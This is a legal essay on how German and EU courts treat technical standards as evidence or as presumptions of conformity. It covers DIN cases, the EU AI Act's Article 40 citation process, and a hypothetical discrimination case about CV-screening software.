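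In a dispute about small sewage plants in Lower Saxony, the technical standard DIN 4261 accepted soakaway pits, but a decree of the state ministry opposed them. In May 1993 the Administrative Court in Braunschweig followed the standard, because the decree gave no substantial technical reasons and so could not rebut the presumption in the standard's favour. The Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg overturned this ruling in June 1996. It considered who had issued each text rather than the quality of the technical arguments, and held that the decree, as an administrative regulation, bound the authority's discretion.

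Limits set by private bodies can gain public authority if the state adopts them. In June 1996 a court in Munich assessed electromagnetic fields under a preliminary standard, DIN VDE 0848. The federal government had recently approved a draft ordinance with the same limits, and the court held that this agreement strengthened the standard's value as evidence. The ordinance would have a stronger effect once in force, because section 906 of the Civil Code would then normally require neighbours to treat fields below the limits as insignificant.

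### The Court of Justice rejects the TA Luft as transposition

Even government regulations, despite their stronger position, did not satisfy European law. A 1980 directive set limits for sulphur dioxide and suspended particles in the air, and Germany argued that the TA Luft had put them into national law. The Commission sued, and on 30 May 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in case C-361/88.

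The directive protects human health, so people whose health is at risk must be able to rely on binding rules in court. Germany could not name a national judgment expressly recognising that the TA Luft had direct effect for third parties as well as binding the administration. Individuals therefore could not be certain of the full extent of their rights, nor polluters of their duties. The TA Luft also covered only industrial plants, whereas the directive covered air pollution from every source. Germany put the limits into an ordinance in 1993.

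German courts could still use the TA Luft in licensing disputes after the ruling. The ruling concerned what a member state must do to transpose a directive that gives people rights, and a practice that courts might develop further was too uncertain for that purpose. A private standard used only as rebuttable evidence would be even less certain.

### What 68 judgments can show

Wilrich's 2016 survey for KAN examined how much of this criticism reached everyday judgments. It covers 69 judgments according to its methods chapter and 68 according to its annex. Wilrich searched two legal databases for terms such as DIN, VDE and VDI. The term DIN alone produced more than ten thousand hits, but thousands were irrelevant, such as cases about works council elections with ballot papers in DIN A4 format.

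Wilrich chose judgments that commented on how standards come about or that concerned safety, and added some unpublished ones from his own collection. Only six of the judgments, arising from four sets of facts, dealt directly with safety at work.

Most of the judgments did not mention who had written the standard. KAN's *Judges consider standards and specifications to be highly "informative"*, an English summary of the study, adds that courts that did discuss the participants did so to confirm a conclusion, never as a substantial ground. That seems too strong for the scaffolding case, in which the Lüneburg court expressly gave particular importance to the committee's composition.

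The courts also ignored a distinction that matters to standards bodies, between the normative part of a standard, which contains its requirements, and the forewords, notes and some annexes, which are only informative. In 2005 a Munich court decided how a shop should check the setting of ski bindings. The normative text of DIN ISO 11088 allowed a shop without a testing device to use another procedure and inform the skier, but the court followed the national foreword, according to which this exception does not apply in Germany.

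A court that treats the normative and informative parts of a standard alike may rely on text that divided the experts. When a committee cannot agree to delete or change a disputed passage, it sometimes moves the passage into an informative section as a compromise. Wilrich notes, however, that for a judge every part of a standard is in a sense informative, because only the statute is binding.

Wilrich also concluded that courts mostly use standards to support a result they have already reached by other means. He found no system in their reasons for considering a standard suitable, which ranged from the committee's reputation to the fact that laypeople could understand the text.

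Wilrich did not choose the judgments at random, so they cannot show how often German courts follow any of these practices, only that each practice exists, including in the highest courts. The selection does strengthen the finding that most of the judgments do not mention who wrote the standards. Wilrich looked for judgments that discussed how standards come about, so an average judgment is probably even less likely to mention this.

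The conclusion that judges cite standards to support results they have already reached is less well supported. A judge's written reasons don't show which came first, and some of Wilrich's cases suggest the opposite. In the climbing-frame case, the court gave the breach of the standard as its only ground for the conviction.

### The 2025 proposal to make the presumption an exception

The construction industry has since revived the debate. Halstenberg (2025) argues in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen* that courts often treat even current technical rules as accepted rules of technology, so builders in effect owe the stricter state of the art.

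The Deutscher Baugerichtstag discussed the problem at its congress in Hamm on 23 and 24 May 2025. Its *Vorstellung der Empfehlungen der Arbeitskreise* (2025) sets three conditions for an accepted rule: it must be scientifically correct, have been evaluated under realistic test conditions, and have been proven in practice over a longer period.

A technical rule would be presumed to meet this definition only in exceptional cases, where its drafters openly showed that the rule was scientifically correct and generally recognised as such, and that the committee had reached consensus. Asserting this would not be enough, and the drafters would have to disclose their sources. A further recommendation is that DIN, VDI and other publishers document their drafting in a uniform way and show the record to outsiders on request.

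*Planungsgrundlagen und Technische Regelwerke* (Stötzler and Stoiber, 2026) reports that about 400 lawyers, judges, experts and planners attended the congress, and that they overwhelmingly approved the statement that the presumption is the exception. They were much more divided on whether someone who follows the accepted rules can still be at fault for building uneconomically. Daniel Schmidt, a member of DIN's board, said in the discussion that DIN standards are one guide to sound technical work but not the only one.

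The proposal responds mainly to the procedural objection. Under it, a party still could not question the committee, but could read its sources and have an expert check them. A recommendation before the Deutscher Baugerichtstag (2023) had based the status of technical rules partly on balanced committees. The 2025 proposal also calls for evidence about the content. It does less to address value judgments, since a committee can fully document how it weighed cost against quiet and still lack the authority to decide.

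The recommendations do not bind any court, and they conflict with the case law of the V Civil Senate. That senate confirmed its presumption in favour of current DIN standards on the day the congress opened. Under the congress's definition, a new edition of a standard could rarely qualify at first, because nobody would yet have used its new provisions long enough to prove them in practice.

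## What legal force do AI standards have under the EU AI Act and in German courts?

Under the EU AI Act, a standard can gain legal force on the day the European Commission cites it, even if nobody has used it yet. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications or acts as a safety component in a medical device. Many of these requirements are worded as openly as the German statutes of the 1970s. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving a figure. European standards committees are to supply the detail, and Article 40 determines what a company gains by following their standards.

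### How Article 40 works

The process begins when the Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. It sent the request for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, a second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026.

JTC 21, a joint committee that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies such as DIN appoint its experts. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. It said they explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote and do not write the text.

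The Commission then assesses the finished standard against the Act and the request. Its checklist covers, for instance, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce the tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried out this assessment on all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. If the Commission is satisfied with the final text, it cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

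Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system meeting it also meets those requirements of the Act that the standard covers (the presumption of conformity). If a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) follows a cited cybersecurity standard, it may still have to show by other means that its training data were suitable. The standard remains voluntary, so a provider can instead prove compliance in another way.

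### One cited standard

By December 2026 only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for providers, appears to have completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

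JTC 21 has published other documents, including a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. Publication alone does not create the presumption. The cybersecurity standard reached public enquiry only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the standard's publication date.

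Even the effect of EN 18286 is open to argument. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for Section 2 of that chapter, which covers the requirements for the system itself. The European Commission's 2025 request likewise mentions only Articles 9 to 15 when it explains the presumption. A court would probably extend the presumption to Article 17 anyway, since citing the standard would otherwise achieve little, but the Act does not clearly provide for this.

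Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The reasons given in the recitals include the delayed standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

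The Commission wanted the obligations to start only after it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The obligations will apply on those dates even if JTC 21 is late again.

Without standards, a manufacturer can also lose the right to assess its own product. Some EU product laws allow manufacturers to do this if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, Article 43 of the AI Act allows it only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2. Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt itself if standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any for the time being.

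### Two kinds of presumption

The presumption of conformity and the German doctrine can apply to the same text, but they work differently.

| | Presumption of conformity | Anticipated expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | An EU regulation and the Commission's citation | The expertise of the people who wrote the standard |
| Whom it binds | Authorities enforcing the Act, and courts reviewing their decisions | Nobody, because the judge evaluates the standard freely |
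| What it establishes | Compliance with the legal requirements that the standard covers | A technical fact or, in the looser sense, what practitioners accept |
| How to rebut it | Show that the system does not meet the standard, or that the standard itself falls short | Convince the judge with other evidence, usually from an expert |

Under EU law, only member states and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A job applicant rejected by an AI system cannot lodge such an objection.

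Citation gives a standard less political backing than the TA Luft has, because the Commission only accepts or refuses a text that a private committee has written.

### Cracks in a Dublin youth centre

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided on 27 October 2016, the Court of Justice considered how far the EU presumption applies in private law. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the rock made it swell, which cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how a harmonised standard for such rock affected the case.

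The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it, because EU legislation gives it legal effects. But the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality and fit for its purpose. The directive behind the standard was meant to remove barriers to trade in construction products, not to regulate what a seller owes a buyer.

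Article 40 is similarly limited, since it creates a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act and does not mention contracts or negligence. A German civil court could therefore accept that an AI system is presumed to comply with the Act and still find that the seller delivered defective software. Extending the ruling from contracts to negligence is an inference, but its reasoning applies to both.

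The Court drew a further consequence on 5 March 2024, when it held in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies, and it had refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests.

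For cited standards, this weakens the old objection that the public generally has no free access. The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly, so that the duty to disclose begins only when a standard is cited and does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. A litigant can ask for the text of EN 18286, but may not be able to find out why the committee chose a particular requirement.

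### How closely must the Commission look?

If a private text becomes part of EU law, it matters how thoroughly a public body has examined it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standardisation and that the process lacked transparency. It argued that the Commission, given its central role, had to ensure that the process complied with the rule of law.

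The European Commission accepted that it must monitor standardisation work and check the resulting standards. But it described standardisation as a private activity and said it had no power to interfere in a standard's technical content, provided that the standard followed the proper procedure and matched the law. Its *General FAQ* on the AI Act, however, says the Commission will review the standards "substantively" before citing them.

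The two statements are compatible up to a point, because refusing to cite a standard is different from rewriting it. Both ideas also appear in the EU's standardisation regulation. Article 10(5) requires the Commission to assess whether a document complies with its request, which could be a fairly formal check. Article 10(6) makes citation depend on whether the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. To decide this for a standard on bias, officials must judge whether its tests would detect discrimination.

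In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent. Her decision concerns good administration, so it does not settle how thorough a review the Court of Justice would require.

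There is little evidence on who writes the standards. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It had no official statistics, and JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A German judge who wanted to heed the 1987 warning about interested drafters would lack the information to check the committee's makeup, as the court in Lüneburg did for scaffolding.

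### Where the German doctrine could still matter

No German court appears to have treated an AI standard as an anticipated expert opinion, so applying the doctrine to AI is an inference from cases about other products. The doctrine would be most obviously useful for standards not cited in the Official Journal of the EU, since the AI Act's presumption of conformity does not cover them.

One of these is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. A German court could still consult it on other questions, such as whether a company had organised its AI development with ordinary care, but it would be poor evidence that a particular product was safe.

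A DIN SPEC, such as DIN SPEC 92001-2 on the robustness of AI, has a weaker claim than a full DIN standard to the factual presumption that the Federal Administrative Court accepted in 1996. DIN allows a small group to write a DIN SPEC without full consensus or a compulsory public enquiry, and the presumption depended on procedural safeguards of this kind.

The doctrine also applies to negligence claims, whether or not the Commission has cited the standard. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code imposes liability for culpable injury to life, health, property and similar rights. A court has to decide what a careful manufacturer would have done, and an AI standard can be evidence of that. As in the breathing monitor case, a manufacturer that knows of a danger the standard does not cover still has to deal with it. Such dangers may arise often with AI, because developers can change a model's behaviour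 with an update long before a committee revises the standard.

The presumption of conformity in Article 40 could directly affect liability under section 823(2), which applies when someone breaches a statute that protects individuals. If courts decide that the AI Act's requirements are such a statute, they will have to determine whether the defendant breached the Act, and the presumption would help the defendant on that question.

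Directive (EU) 2024/2853 also sets new product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act to transpose the directive. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence.

Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the damage suffered. A requirement of the AI Act might qualify, but a voluntary standard does not. Compliance with a standard does not rule out a defect. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements, but a manufacturer could hardly rely on this if it was free to choose another solution. The standard would mainly serve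 as evidence of how safe people could expect the product to be.

### Young standards and value judgments

AI standards are too new to be presumed to state the accepted rules of technology. Practitioners have had only a few months to try EN 18286, and the Baugerichtstag's 2025 definition would require them to have proven it over a longer period. The AI Act, however, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase that combines elements of the lower two benchmarks in the Kalkar decision. A German court could accept a new standard as evidence of advanced methods and still find that it was not yet an accepted rule.

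How the standards were developed may also count against them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the organisations skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. The court in Lüneburg inferred general acceptance from an unchanged final text for scaffolding. A court could not draw the same inference here, because the committee may have postponed a serious objection.

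Rules on bias strike a balance between competing interests, as the noise values in DIN 18005 do. If 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, a system that invites exactly the qualified applicants invites more men than women. A system that invites 40 of each turns away at least 10 qualified men and invites at least 10 unqualified women. A statistician can measure both effects but cannot calculate which result is fairer, especially if earlier discrimination explains the difference in qualifications.

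Citation gives a committee's answer some public backing, much as the federal government's agreement strengthened the draft standard on electromagnetic fields in 1996. But the Commission may never have considered the choice between the two results if it leaves the technical content to the committee. The objection is weaker for standards on logging or on testing whether small input changes alter the output, because these questions are mainly technical. A court could use such a standard much as the court in Arnsberg used the one on vibration.

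### Hypothetical: a CV-screening system

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells new software that ranks job applications. By then the Commission has cited a standard on bias, which requires developers to compare the average ranking of men and women. The software passes even though it ranks women returning from parental leave far down the list, because it ranks other women slightly above the men and the averages match.

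If a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, receives complaints about the software, it must presume that the software meets the requirements the standard covers. It therefore first examines whether the standard covers disadvantages within the group of women. If it doesn't, the provider must prove compliance on this point in another way. If the standard does cover them but its test is inadequate, the authority can act under Article 79 and cite the standard's shortcomings as the reason. The Commission then reviews the national measure and, if it finds the measure justified, must also review the standard. Under Article 82, the authority can even demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

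A rejected applicant also claims damages. Her most promising claim is against the employer under the General Equal Treatment Act, Germany's anti-discrimination law. If she proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The presumption of conformity does not settle whether the employer discriminated against her. The employer can submit the test results as evidence, and the applicant can respond with an expert who analyses the returning mothers separately.

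A claim against the software company would be harder, for reasons unrelated to the standard. Section 823(1) does not protect against purely financial loss, and the new product liability rules do not cover discrimination as such, although they do cover medically recognised psychological harm. If the court found a legally protected injury, the company could use its compliance with the standard as evidence of care in a negligence claim.

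Suppose the same tests appeared only in a DIN SPEC, without a citation. The company would lose the presumption before the authority and have to show for each requirement that its software complied. The damages case would change much less. The judge would hear the same experts on the same tests, and the company would lose only the argument that the Commission had reviewed the tests.

When this type of software first went on the market could matter more than the citation. If the company had lawfully put it on the market before the Act's cut-off date, Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that the company could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until the design changed significantly. The applicant could still sue the employer for discrimination.
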